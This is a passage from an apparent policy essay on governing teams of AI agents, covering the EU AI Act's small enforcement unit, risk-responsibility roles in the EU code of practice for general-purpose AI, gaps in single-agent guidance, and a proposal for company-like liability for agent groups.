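Enforcement also concentrates on models and the companies that make them. On 2 August 2026, the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A team of 36 could examine a few important models in depth but could not follow the daily interactions of millions of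 agents.

A provision in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits the evidence on agent teams well. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that this works. The people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, much as the designated safety lead in the sepsis experiment needed both the duty to check the whole program and the authority to change it. However, the code assigns these roles inside one provider, and a network that spans several companies has no equivalent.

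Official guidance for organisations that use agents has a similar gap. Reid and colleagues list recent advice from Singapore's government and from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its partners as guidance on governing single agents. They argue that such guidance is necessary but not enough, because some failures occur only when agents interact.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest creating a legal structure for groups of agents similar to that of a company. When many employees each contribute a little to a harmful decision, a court can hold the company liable without finding one person who caused all of it. This could work for a lasting group of agents with an owner and money set aside for claims. But a group may form to make one booking and dissolve a minute later, without the address, assets and directors that a company has. A court would then have to divide the damages among the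 agents' owners, which it could do only if it could identify them and reconstruct what each agent did.
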